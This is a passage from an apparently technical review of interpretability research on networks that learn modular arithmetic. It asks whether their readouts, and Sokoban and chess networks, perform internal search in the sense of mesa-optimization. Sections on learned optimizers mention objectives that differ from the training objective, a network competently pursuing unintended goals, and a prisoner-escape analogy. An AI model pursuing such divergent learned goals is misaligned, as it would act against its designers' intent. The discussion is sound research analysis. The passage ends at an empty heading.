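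The smaller circuit made the network easier to prune and retrain. The researchers deleted neurons in order of outgoing weight, smallest first, and could remove 62% of them from the compact network before accuracy fell below 90%, compared with 20% from the spread-out one. They then trained both addition networks on subtraction. The compact one learned it in 640 passes instead of 1,540, largely because its nearly unused neurons were available for the new task.

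Some learning rules never led to generalization. Four of them, including one that sends error signals backwards through fixed random weights, fitted all the training pairs but stayed near 0% accuracy on the remaining pairs for 15,000 passes. Sager and colleagues measured how much weight each network had left in the directions that don't affect its training predictions, the same directions as in Kim's analysis. The averages ranged from 5.3 to 8.5 for rules that led to grokking and from 26 to 135 for rules that did not. This is good evidence that removing weight from those directions matters, although the measure did not predict which runs under the same rule would grok.

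### What remains when training stops

A trained network takes a and b as input, applies its fixed weights and outputs logits. It cannot compute the training loss because it is not given the right answer, and it does not compute a gradient or an alternative set of weights. A network with Gromov's hand-written weights adds correctly without any training, so the circuit does not need the loss function to work.

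The loss function shapes the weights during training but is not used when the network computes an answer. The weights could still encode some other objective, because gradient descent favors whatever lowers the loss, and a network that searched internally for high-scoring options could in principle lower it. Ruling out such a search requires examining the circuits themselves.

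## How far the generalization reaches

The accuracy described so far, whether measured or proved, applies to the pairs in one finite table. How far it extends beyond that table depends on whether the change is to the choice of withheld pairs, the symbols, the modulus or the number of terms in the sum.

### New pairs of familiar numbers

In the table that Nanda and colleagues used, each number occurs in 225 of the 12,769 pairs, and about 67 of those were in the training set. The chance that a random split would leave any number out of the training set entirely is less than one in 10³². "Perfect extrapolation" therefore means that the network correctly answers every new pair of numbers, each of which it saw many times in training.

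A held-out pair (a, b) is easier to predict when its mirror image (b, a) is in the training set. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) reports that about a third of the held-out pairs had this advantage when networks trained on 33% of the table for addition modulo 61. Networks can also generalize without mirror images in the training set. In ten further runs that used 55% of the table and a split with no such pairs, median held-out accuracy still passed 90%, though one run failed.

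A harder test is to withhold a whole block of the table. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) used Zhong and colleagues' settings for addition modulo 59 and changed only the split. They withheld a square around the pair (29, 29), about 8% of the table, and trained on the rest, which is more than the 80% that gives perfect accuracy with a random split. In five runs, accuracy inside the square rose after the networks had fitted their training pairs, but they still got patches of the square wrong.

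A network trained from scratch starts with no information about the order of the numbers, so for it the square is just a set of 17 numbers that never occur together in training. Each of the 17 still occurs with all 42 other numbers, in both positions, so the training pairs contain enough information to place it on a circle. A complete Clock would fill the square correctly, because its formula works for every pair. The experiment therefore shows that training doesn't reliably find a complete circuit when the training data has a systematic gap. A possible reason is that some weights fit all the training pairs and give wrong answers only for pairs drawn from the 17, which the training loss can't penalize. Hu and colleagues measured only accuracy, so it isn't clear what circuits these networks had.

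Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, on addition modulo 113 and withheld a square block of 441 input pairs. Accuracy fell inside the square, and it also fell there when they moved or enlarged the square. They concluded that transformers reason from similar cases instead of rules. That conclusion goes too far for networks trained on random splits, where ablations show that a general formula produces the answers. But the GPT-2 result means that a perfect score on randomly withheld pairs does not guarantee accuracy when pairs are withheld in other ways.

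### Symbols that training never used

Hu and colleagues made sure that every symbol in their tests also occurred in training, since no rule could be learned otherwise. Each number's embedding comes from a lookup table, and training adjusts the embedding of 57 only through pairs that contain 57. Without such pairs, the embedding keeps its random initial direction while weight decay shrinks it, by a factor of more than 10¹⁷ over the 40,000 steps that Nanda and colleagues used. The later layers would receive practically nothing from it, and any two untrained numbers would produce the same output.

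The number 57 would still occur as an answer, for example to 50 + 7, so the last matrix would learn its position on each circle. This doesn't help with 57 as an input, because that network stores inputs and answers in separate weights. If one withholds only a row, so that 57 never occurs on the left, a network that uses one embedding for both sides can still learn 57 from its appearances on the right, but a network with separate left and right embeddings, like those for permutations, has no examples from which to learn the left embedding of 57.

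*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that training can't teach a model to tell apart answers that never occur in the training data. The proof covers any learning method that treats the answer labels alike, as standard optimizers do when the last layer starts from independent random weights. Swapping the names of two missing answers leaves the training data unchanged, so the method can only guess among them. If K of the p answers are missing, the expected error rate on all inputs is at least (K − 1)/p, which is about 9% for ten missing answers out of 97.

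The problem also affects larger models. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, studied the output vectors of symbols that never occur in training. They proved that each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

1 − ηλ + ηr²P

where η and λ are again the learning rate and the strength of weight decay, r limits the size of the final activations, and P is the highest probability that the model gives to either symbol on a training example. Once the model has learned that these symbols don't occur, P is tiny, the factor falls below 1 and the vectors converge. They observed this in transformers trained on logic puzzles, and also found signs of it among the 99 unused symbols in Google's Gemma 3 models. Less extreme neglect has a cost too: *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) reports that the embeddings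 of rare symbols are slow to update, which can hold back generalization.

Lazić and colleagues got transformers to reason with new symbols by varying the training data, adding a shortcut for copying symbols from the input, and freezing or periodically resetting the embeddings. But the prompt in a logic puzzle includes what follows from a symbol such as A, while a bare question about 57 + b gives no information about 57.

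### Groups and moduli supplied in the prompt

A prompt can supply that information for arithmetic as well. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a transformer on sequences of up to 200 products from small groups. The products were written with 16 symbols whose meanings changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to infer each symbol's meaning from the earlier products. It reached nearly perfect accuracy, even on eight-element groups that were not in its training data.

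It did so without circles, because a symbol's embedding can't store an angle if the symbol stands for something different each time. Instead, the model copied earlier answers (including those of mirror-image products), recognized the identity element, and eliminated candidates. Elimination works because no element appears twice in a row or column of a group's table, as in a Sudoku. On test sequences where copying was impossible, recognizing the identity could solve 28.7% of the problems and elimination another 39.1%. The model was much worse at chaining products through the associative law, with about 60% accuracy on problems designed to test it. This generalization reaches further than the Clock's, but it comes from a different mechanism and needs many solved examples in every prompt.

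In principle, the Clock works for any modulus, and Gromov's recipe gives a set of weights for any p, but a trained network has one modulus built into its weights. With modulus 59, the numbers 0 and 59 must share a position on every circle. In the network for modulus 113, 59 steps at frequency 14 make 7.31 turns, so the two positions are almost a third of a turn apart. Given 40 + 30, this network outputs 70, and no input can request the remainder modulo 59. A new modulus requires a new embedding and new output weights.

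In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao, Doshi and colleagues, 2025), transformers had to infer the modulus from the sequence they were continuing. Each number in a sequence was a times the previous one plus c, modulo m, and the values of a, c and m differed between sequences. Models with at least three layers could predict sequences for moduli that were not in the training data, up to 65,536. They first estimated the modulus, then used its prime factors to predict the next number. In the standard set-up, the training moduli extended to 1.2 times the largest test modulus, so the new moduli fell within the training range. Good results also required training on many different moduli, numbering roughly a quarter of the test modulus.

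### Sums of any length

Huang and Li studied whether networks trained on short sums can add longer ones. The input x lists how often each number occurs, so for 5 + 5 + 8 it has a 2 in the place for 5 and a 1 in the place for 8. The hidden layer applies either ReLU or the sine function.

With sine, two neurons are enough. Give the first neuron the weight 2πr/p for each number r. Its preactivation is then 2π/p times the whole sum, and because the sine function ignores full turns, its activation is sin(2πy/p), where y is the remainder. The second neuron has the same weights plus a constant that shifts its preactivation by a quarter turn, which gives cos(2πy/p). With suitable output weights, the logit for an answer c is

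cos(2π(y − c)/p)

This is the Clock formula with a single frequency. The formula doesn't depend on the number of terms, so the same two neurons give exact results for sums of any length. The margin is as small as in any single-frequency Clock.

Huang and Li prove that a ReLU network without bias terms can't do modular addition exactly for two input lengths that leave different remainders modulo p. Multiplying such a network's input by a positive number multiplies every logit by the same factor, so the prediction stays the same. The inputs 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 are multiples of each other, so they get the same answer, although their sums are 2 and 3. They also prove that a ReLU network needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons to add m numbers exactly modulo p.

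The experiments used networks with 1,024 neurons, trained on sums of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 and 19 numbers and tested on sums of up to 811 numbers. With enough training data, about 8,000 examples, the sine networks were almost perfect at every length. The ReLU networks did poorly even on the lengths they had trained on and fell to chance on longer ones. Each result is the best of seven weight-decay settings for that test length, which somewhat overstates the performance of both kinds of network.

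The theorems only partly explain the ReLU networks' failure. The first rules out perfect accuracy, but for lengths 2 and 3 the only direct conflicts come from sums that repeat a single number, which are a small share of all inputs. The second requires only eight neurons for modulus 97 and 811 terms. A likelier cause is that these networks' predictions depend only on the proportions in which the numbers occur, and replacing one of 811 numbers changes the answer while barely changing those proportions.

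The sine networks also succeeded in part because their designers built a periodic function into every neuron, though the networks still had to learn the modulus. Every number in the long sums had already appeared in the short ones.

Long sums are hard for ordinary transformers even when the training and test sums have the same length. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024), a standard transformer trained on sums of 16 numbers modulo 257 got 1.3% of them right. A modified loss and a training set with a special mix of examples raised this to 99.8%, but the measure accepts any answer within 0.5% of the modulus, so an answer off by one counts as correct. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) points out that a model trained on easier sums with many zeros can do well on those and still fail on sums without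 zeros, which make up most of the test.

If a model reads numbers digit by digit, the modulus affects how far it can generalize. According to a theorem in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024), an ideally trained model generalizes to longer numbers if the modulus divides a power of 10. A remainder modulo 100, for example, depends only on the last two digits. For moduli such as 7, every additional digit can affect the remainder, and the theorem predicts that the model will have difficulty with longer numbers.

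### Adding pictures of numbers

In all these experiments, each number is a fixed symbol or a string of digits. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used pictures instead in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*. A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Their model receives two handwritten letters, with A to W standing for 0 to 22, and draws the letter for their sum modulo 23. They trained it on 90% of the pairs, and whenever they withheld (a, b), they also withheld (b, a).

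With a single picture per letter, the task is almost the same as with symbols. The model grokked, and four frequencies dominated its attention layer. The preactivations of the next layer contained the products that the Clock needs. One combination of them, for example, was close to

138,910 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 139,849 sin(wa) sin(wb)

with coefficients that differ in size by less than 1%. The trigonometric formulas explained 87 to 96% of the variance at the four frequencies. Since these products are present before the nonlinear function acts, attention must have done the multiplying here. That is closer to the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it than to the network of Nanda and colleagues. The evidence comes from fitting formulas to activations, without the ablations that supported the earlier account.

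The same design no longer generalized with 256 pictures of each letter, even when Kim and colleagues made it wider. It generalized once they added a layer before attention, and this layer clustered the pictures by letter. The circuit can add angles only after the network has identified the number each picture represents.

The model now drew its answer in 50 steps. To find out when it computed the sum, Kim and colleagues replaced the unfinished drawing with a noisy picture of a wrong letter. When they did this early, the model could still turn the picture into the right letter. From step 20 onwards, it only cleaned up the wrong one. The concentration on a few frequencies also broke down at about that time, in models with several moduli and two sets of characters. The model therefore seems to compute the sum first and use the remaining steps to draw the answer.

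The final accuracy was 94 to 95%, as measured by a separate network that classified the drawings. According to the appendix, the 5,819 test examples cover all 529 pairs of numbers, most of which were also in training, so accuracy on the withheld pairs alone could be lower. The test pictures also seem to come from the same pool of 256 per letter. The circuit can therefore work with varied pictures of known numbers, which is a real extension, but the experiment didn't test it on new numbers.

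### Arithmetic in language models

Language models have to add numbers of any size, and their training covers only a tiny fraction of the possible sums. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that wave-like number representations are also common across language models. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Kantamneni and Tegmark found in 2025 that language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight axis for size, and add a and b by building the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b. In a paper listed in *Beyond the Readout* (2026), Nikankin and colleagues argued instead that the models use "a bag of heuristics", a phrase from the paper's title, rather than a general algorithm.

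A model can have a wave-like representation without using a Clock with the expected period. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers, rather than moving six steps around the circle on which it represents the months. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from a month question into an unrelated addition problem, the model usually answered with the unreduced sum, such as 14 (or sometimes 114).

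The addition relies on 28 neurons in one layer, which form groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. These periods suit decimal numbers, and the model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. For steps of up to one full cycle, it answered 82% of the month questions correctly, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. Most of its mistakes came when the answer passed the end of the cycle. The model could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24.

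In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied plain addition by having the model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. To write a digit, the model needs the carry from the columns to its right. If the next two columns add up to 14 and 11, they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. They found that the model's activations vary smoothly with this sum instead of jumping from one whole number to the next. They attribute its errors to noise. If the true sum is 0.98, the carry should be 0, but a small disturbance can push the model's estimate past 1 and make the digit one too high.

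Both models are small by current standards, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best systems, but the contrast in mechanism is still informative. A network for addition modulo 113 also works with imprecise waves, but it has only 113 possible answers, and its margin is large enough that the imprecision causes no errors on any of the 12,769 input pairs, which can be checked by running them all. When sums can be any size, some will always fall close to a carry threshold, and no finite test can cover them all.

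## What search inside a network would look like

A network that answers all 12,769 pairs correctly could be using a fixed rule or a search, because both can produce the same outputs. Telling them apart requires a definition based on what happens inside the network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition, which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented in the system.

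Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the network a mesa-optimizer (a learned optimizer). Its objective may differ from the one used in training. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without running any search. Its designer did the searching earlier by comparing possible caps.

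### Three marks to look for

The definition has three parts, and each suggests a test.

Search inside a network would have three parts. The first is a represented objective, meaning some weights or activations that represent what counts as a good result. Changing them should change which option the network chooses. The second is an evaluation of candidates. For a given input, the network must represent several options, or their predicted outcomes, and how good each one is. The third is a selection that depends on those evaluations, so raising a rejected option's score far enough should make the network choose it.

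A system can have one mark of search without the others. An ordinary thermostat stores its target temperature but never compares two courses of action. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, so there will be borderline cases.

### When search should pay

Hubinger and colleagues expected search only in some tasks. They point out that noughts and crosses doesn't need search, because a few simple rules give perfect play. They expected search to be more useful in tasks where situations vary so much that most of them are new.

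They illustrate this with a small model. One bit of optimization halves the set of remaining options. Suppose that a task has N different situations, each requiring its own policy, and that training supplies P bits in total. Building a network that can do x bits of search whenever it runs costs f(x) of those bits, and the rest must be shared among all the situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

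An extra bit of search is worthwhile if training uses fewer than N bits to produce it, so search becomes more worthwhile as N grows. In this model, no policy works in two situations, whereas in modular addition one formula covers every pair.

A second argument is that training that favours short descriptions might produce a general program for solving mazes, because such a program takes less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post from 2022, objects that this holds only if computation is unlimited. Otherwise, search uses computation and memory that could have gone into a better direct policy. Hubinger and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, expecting a penalty on running time to discourage search and a memory for intermediate results to encourage it.

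In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, one reader proposed a game in which seemingly no collection of rules, however large, can replace search. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string, and after each turn a cryptographic function scrambles the string. After ten turns, the first bit decides who wins. Scrambling destroys any pattern that a rule of thumb could use, but a player who tries out all the continuations can play perfectly. If the game starts from an empty string, there are only 1,023 positions in which to choose a letter, so a network could memorize them. Starting from a random string prevents this.

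### Definitions based on behaviour

A rival approach ignores the inside of the system. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of predicting what a system does. A device description lists which output follows which input. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. If both kinds of description start with equal probability, Bayes' rule gives

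P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the agent descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device descriptions. In one version, every extra bit in a description halves its initial weight. If two descriptions predict the behaviour equally well and one is ten bits shorter, it ends up with about 1,000 times the weight.

A falling stone is easier to predict with Newton's laws than by assuming it wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally short. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo counts as an agent, even though Orseau and colleagues call it entirely reactive, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

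This account explains well when it is useful to talk about goals, but it can't establish whether a network searches, because it classifies a searching network and a lookup table with the same outputs in the same way. The classification also depends on the observer's prior. If the prior is based on length alone, the device description is never more than a fixed amount longer than the agent description, because it may include a whole planning program. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a prior that also counts running time.

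*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts another definition of an agent, from Kenton and colleagues (2023): a system that would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. This definition also concerns how a system responds, regardless of the computation that produces the response.

### Control without search

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that "optimization" covers two different kinds of process, selection and control. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and output only the best. A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't go back and fly another route, so every correction matters. It may even calculate its course from a formula, using a simple model of where its target is, without comparing alternatives.

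Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection but not control. Demski thinks it therefore excludes powerful systems such as plants, which reach complicated goals with no apparent representation of a target. Selection and control can also be nested, as when a chess program controls the course of a game by selecting each move. Demski offers no formal criterion for the distinction and wonders whether it separates kinds of system or only ways of analysing them.

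In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Barnett (2019) objects that most human behaviour doesn't fit the definition either, although humans are supposed to be the standard example of learned optimizers. He also describes a network that collects keys in a maze by following the wall until a key is in sight and then moving towards it. The network seems to search for keys, but the only selection inside it is the last step, which takes the largest output value, and Barnett doesn't think this makes it an optimizer. It could still do harm by competently pursuing keys when its designers wanted something else.

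One reply to Barnett is that a prisoner who plans an escape for one hour a day lives much like one who never plans, but is nearly as great a security risk as one who plans all day. By this analogy, even a small amount of explicit search matters, so the definition needn't describe everything a system does.

These objections are strongest against using the definition to decide which systems are dangerous, since a system without internal search may still be dangerous or have goals in a looser sense. A definition in terms of internal steps is right for the narrower question of what a network computes, because researchers can check it against the network's weights and activations.

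### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. Training rewarded the network for playing well but gave it no model of the game for simulating moves.

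The network is recurrent, which means it carries activations over from one step to the next. It runs through its three layers three times before every move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

Bush and colleagues required evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of activations. One probe predicted, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, or that the player never would. Another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off the square. Both did far better than probes trained on the board alone. A probe needed only the 32 numbers for a square, and adding those of its neighbours barely helped.

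When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed routes from boxes to targets, although some had gaps. The routes grew over successive passes, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several growing at once. In some levels, the network first represented an obvious route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. These examples are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues picked them out by inspection, so they are weaker than the evidence that the network has plans.

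They then edited the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route and added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the probe's direction for moving along it. An edit succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Player takes long route | With random vectors | Box takes long route | With random vectors |
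|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples shown, the edit also changed the decoded plan on squares it did not touch, so the network had apparently replanned around it. The random vectors succeeded more often than one might expect. Their results for the player varied by more than 30 percentage points between sets of vectors, and some vectors may simply have disrupted the short route.

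Bush and colleagues gave the network 15 more passes through its layers by making the player stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games. The decoded plans matched the later moves increasingly well over these passes. Among versions of the network saved during training, those whose plans were easier to decode solved more additional levels when given the five steps. Extra time would help an unfinished search but would have no obvious benefit for a fixed list of reactions to the current board.

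### Routes that compete

The probes show that plans exist but not how the weights build them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. Each of its three layers has 32 numbers per square, which they call channels, for a total of 96. They found that 59 of these channels store routes. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed to the right.

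Weights between these channels extend a route by about one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it, so another route can replace it. When two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and soon only the one with the slightly higher value remains. In a level with two equally good routes, deleting the weights that cause this suppression left both active.

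Taufeeque and colleagues also erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing this in the 59 route channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it in a random 37 of the route channels still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that learned optimizers that act in an environment exist, and that this network is one. The evidence is good for two of the marks of search, since the network represents competing routes and its choice depends on their relative strength. The objective is harder to identify. Targets produce positive values and obstacles negative ones, and they compare these values to a value function, which estimates how much reward a choice will bring.

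Each step reduced the reward by 0.1 points in training, but the route values don't fall with length. The network usually takes shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. The preference for short routes therefore comes from the timing of the process rather than from the route values. Whether this objective counts as "explicitly represented" depends on how strictly one reads those words.

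### Look-ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves in a single forward pass. In puzzles it solved, a probe could predict its next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. Overwriting the activations on that later move's target square made the right first move much less likely (a typical drop would be from 50% to 13%). Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, which they would call search.

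*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that a chess network considers several lines of play and handles information about positions up to seven moves ahead. A network that processes the board only once is therefore not necessarily reactive, although Orseau and colleagues assumed that AlphaGo's was.

Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the same network would choose after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described was still working in these positions. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's second output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the right move above the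 position after the chosen move.

Most of the correct moves were sacrifices or other forcing moves, and the last layers increasingly favoured safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations away from safer play, the network found the correct move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

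## Whether scoring every answer is a search

Each of these networks gives every possible answer a logit and predicts the answer with the largest one. Hubinger and colleagues include "possible outputs" among the things an optimizer can search through. Read literally, their definition seems to cover a network for addition modulo 113, which scores 113 candidates and predicts the one with the highest score.

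The papers on the circuits use similar language. Zhong and colleagues define the prediction as the answer that maximizes the logit, and Chughtai and colleagues prove their algorithm correct by showing that the right answer maximizes the character. But these papers don't discuss whether the computation is a search, so answering the objection requires some inference beyond what they report.

### The circuits side by side

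| | Clock | Pizza | Matrix products | Cosets and ρ-sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Points on several circles | Points on several circles | Entries of the matrices for a and b | One value for each coset |
| Nonlinear step | Multiplies coordinates | Doubles the midpoint's angle | Multiplies the two matrices | Compares a value from a with a value from b |
| Readout | Dot product with each answer's point | Dot product with each answer's point | Dot product with each answer's matrix entries | Dot product with each answer's matrix entries |
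| Known failures | Tiny margin with only one circle | Pairs nearly opposite on a circle | Ties if several elements share a matrix; nobody has shown how the neurons multiply | 45 of 100 networks deviate from the account |
| Represented objective | At most the output weights | At most the output weights | At most the output weights | At most the output weights |
| Evaluation of candidates | One score each, all at once | One score each, all at once | One score each, all at once | One score each, all at once |
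| Selection | Outside the network | Outside the network | Outside the network | Outside the network |

The Clock column also covers multiplication modulo a prime, with the numbers ordered by their logarithms. It describes an ideal case, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the pure Clock does not arise naturally in training. The last two columns give competing accounts of the same permutation networks.

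All the circuits are alike on the three marks of search, so the objection applies to all of them or to none. They differ in what they have computed by the time the candidate answers enter the computation.

### Adding before comparing

The most direct reply is that the network adds the numbers before it compares the result with the candidates. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the Clock produces a point at 102.9 degrees on a circle. Dividing that angle by 51.4 degrees, the size of one step, gives 2 without checking any candidate. On this view, the last matrix only converts the answer from a point on the circle into a list of logits.

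In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained, the ten sums that feed the readout are only approximately clean coordinates of a + b, which explain 93.2 to 98.2% of their variance. If the rest behaves like random error, the direction on any one circle is typically off by 6 to 11 degrees, while neighbouring positions are only 3.2 degrees apart. (The 6 to 11 degrees is a rough estimate from the paper's figures and does not appear in the paper.) A single circle would then often point to the wrong answer, and only the combined scores from all five would identify the right one.

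The readout therefore also corrects errors, much as a radio receiver matches a noisy signal to the closest valid message. Correcting errors is closer to a search than changing the format is. But the errors are by-products of the ReLU neurons, and the network does better without them. Its loss fell when Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the parts that depend on a + b.

The transformer encodes the sum in a list of 128 numbers. One matrix maps the 512 activations to this list, and a second matrix turns the list into logits. The ten sums can be read from the 128 numbers before any candidate's weights are applied.

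A plain network with one hidden layer has no such place. If hₘ is the activation of neuron m and φₘ its phase, the logit for c at one frequency is a single sum that can be written in two ways:

Σₘ hₘ cos(wc + 2φₘ) = cos(wc) · Σₘ hₘ cos(2φₘ) − sin(wc) · Σₘ hₘ sin(2φₘ)

On the left side of the equation, every neuron contributes to the candidate's score, as in the majority vote that He and colleagues describe. On the right, two sums encode a + b, and the candidate's weights are applied afterwards. The two sides are equal, so for this network, "adding before comparing" describes the algebra rather than the order of the network's steps.

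### Partial votes

A circuit can choose an answer by voting without testing candidates. McCracken and colleagues outline such a circuit for moduli with several factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13. It has one neuron for each remainder the sum can leave after division by 7 and one for each remainder after division by 13, for a total of 20. For any input, two neurons are active, and each adds one vote to every answer with its remainder. The right answer gets two votes, 18 others get one and 72 get none. No single neuron represents the sum, but the two active neurons together identify it before the readout adds up any votes.

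The Pizza algorithm encodes the sum less evenly, because the midpoint of two inputs that are nearly opposite on the circle lies close to the centre. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found traces of this with both trained and constant attention. In both cases, the logits form a ring with some thickness instead of a thin circle, because their strength still depends on a − b.

Zhong and colleagues also mention a version of the Pizza for which the reply would fail. For each candidate c, the network could take the dot product of the midpoint with (cos(wc/2), sin(wc/2)) and use its absolute value as the score. For 3 + 6 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the score is 0.223 for candidate 2 and 0.200 for candidates 1 and 3. Each candidate would have its own pair of ReLU neurons, and the network would never double the angle to get a point at a + b. This network would really test every answer in parallel, but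 they report that trained networks don't commonly use this method.

The coset circuits look harder to defend as algorithms without search, because each neuron only provides evidence against a set of answers. There should be a fixed procedure that recovers the product from the hidden layer without trying candidates. It isn't enough for the hidden layer to determine the product, since the two inputs already do.

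For an ideal ρ-set circuit, there is one. Wu and colleagues don't mention it, but it follows from their formula. For the standard representation of the permutations of five objects, everything that reaches the readout fits into a 4 × 4 matrix N. The logit for c is the sum of the products of matching entries in N and ρ(c). Rearranging their formula gives

N = ρ(a) P ρ(b) = ρ(ab) · S, with S = ρ(b)⁻¹ P ρ(b)

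If the five input values all differ, P is symmetric and only stretches space by positive factors along perpendicular directions. S does the same along other directions. ρ(ab) is a rotation or reflection, so it changes no lengths. The standard polar decomposition splits N into this stretch and ρ(ab), which gives ρ(ab) without comparing any candidates. Similarly, the Pizza's point encodes the answer in its direction but not its length.

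However, the network decodes N only by comparing it with the matrices of all 120 candidates. It does not carry out a polar decomposition, and the stretch affects the scores. When the input values are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and both inputs are the identity, the right answer scores 8 and the wrong candidate that swaps objects 1 and 2 scores 6. For some other pairs whose product is also the identity, the right answer still scores 8, but the same wrong candidate scores 0. If the hidden layer passed on only the product, the wrong candidate would score the same for all these pairs.

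The reply is therefore strong for the Clock and good for the Pizza. For coset circuits, it shows that the product is present, but in a form the network can use only by scoring candidates. For the 45 networks that deviate from the ρ-set account, nobody understands their circuits well enough to say whether the reply holds.

### One fixed matrix

The comparison itself is multiplication by a fixed matrix, which rules out a search that uses the results for some candidates to decide which to examine next, but not an exhaustive search. Suppose a network predicted the outcome of each of 113 plans and took the dot product of each prediction with a description of the desired outcome. That last step would also be linear, and most people would call the whole process a search.

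A better reason to doubt that the readout is a search is that searching would not help. Search is useful when checking a candidate is easier than producing it. For example, one can find a factor of 91 by trying small numbers, because it is easy to check whether 7 divides 91. In the Clock, checking even one candidate requires the coordinates of a + b, which already determine the answer.

The scores also make a strange objective, because they don't rank answers by how close they are to the sum. With equal coefficients on the five key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' network, the right answer scores 5. The best wrong answers are off by 16 and score about 2.6, while an answer that is off by 1 scores about −2.0. The order of the wrong answers is a side effect of which frequencies the network happened to learn, and it doesn't affect the prediction as long as the right answer comes first.

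### Scores without consequences

A logit measures how well an answer fits the encoded sum. The network does not represent what would happen if it gave that answer. Game-playing systems that use a Q-network also score every option and select the highest, but those scores estimate the future reward of each move.

But the definition does not require predicted outcomes. In *Two senses of “optimizer”*, Joar Skalse, a co-author of Hubinger's, distinguishes optimizers that solve a computational optimization problem, as a linear program solver does, from those that push their environment in some direction, as people do. A linear program solver needs no model of what will happen after it prints its solution. The addition networks do not predict consequences, so they are not optimizers of their environment, but they may still solve an optimization problem internally.

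Nothing in the network uses the highest-scoring answer. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, competing routes suppress each other inside the network, and the result affects later computation. It matters less that the modular arithmetic network never takes the maximum. It outputs all the logits, and separate code picks the largest. Training doesn't pick a winner either, because the loss uses the softmax probabilities. But whether picking the largest logit counts as part of the system depends on where one draws the boundary, and a search would hardly stop being one because its last step ran in another program.

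### If every classifier is an optimizer

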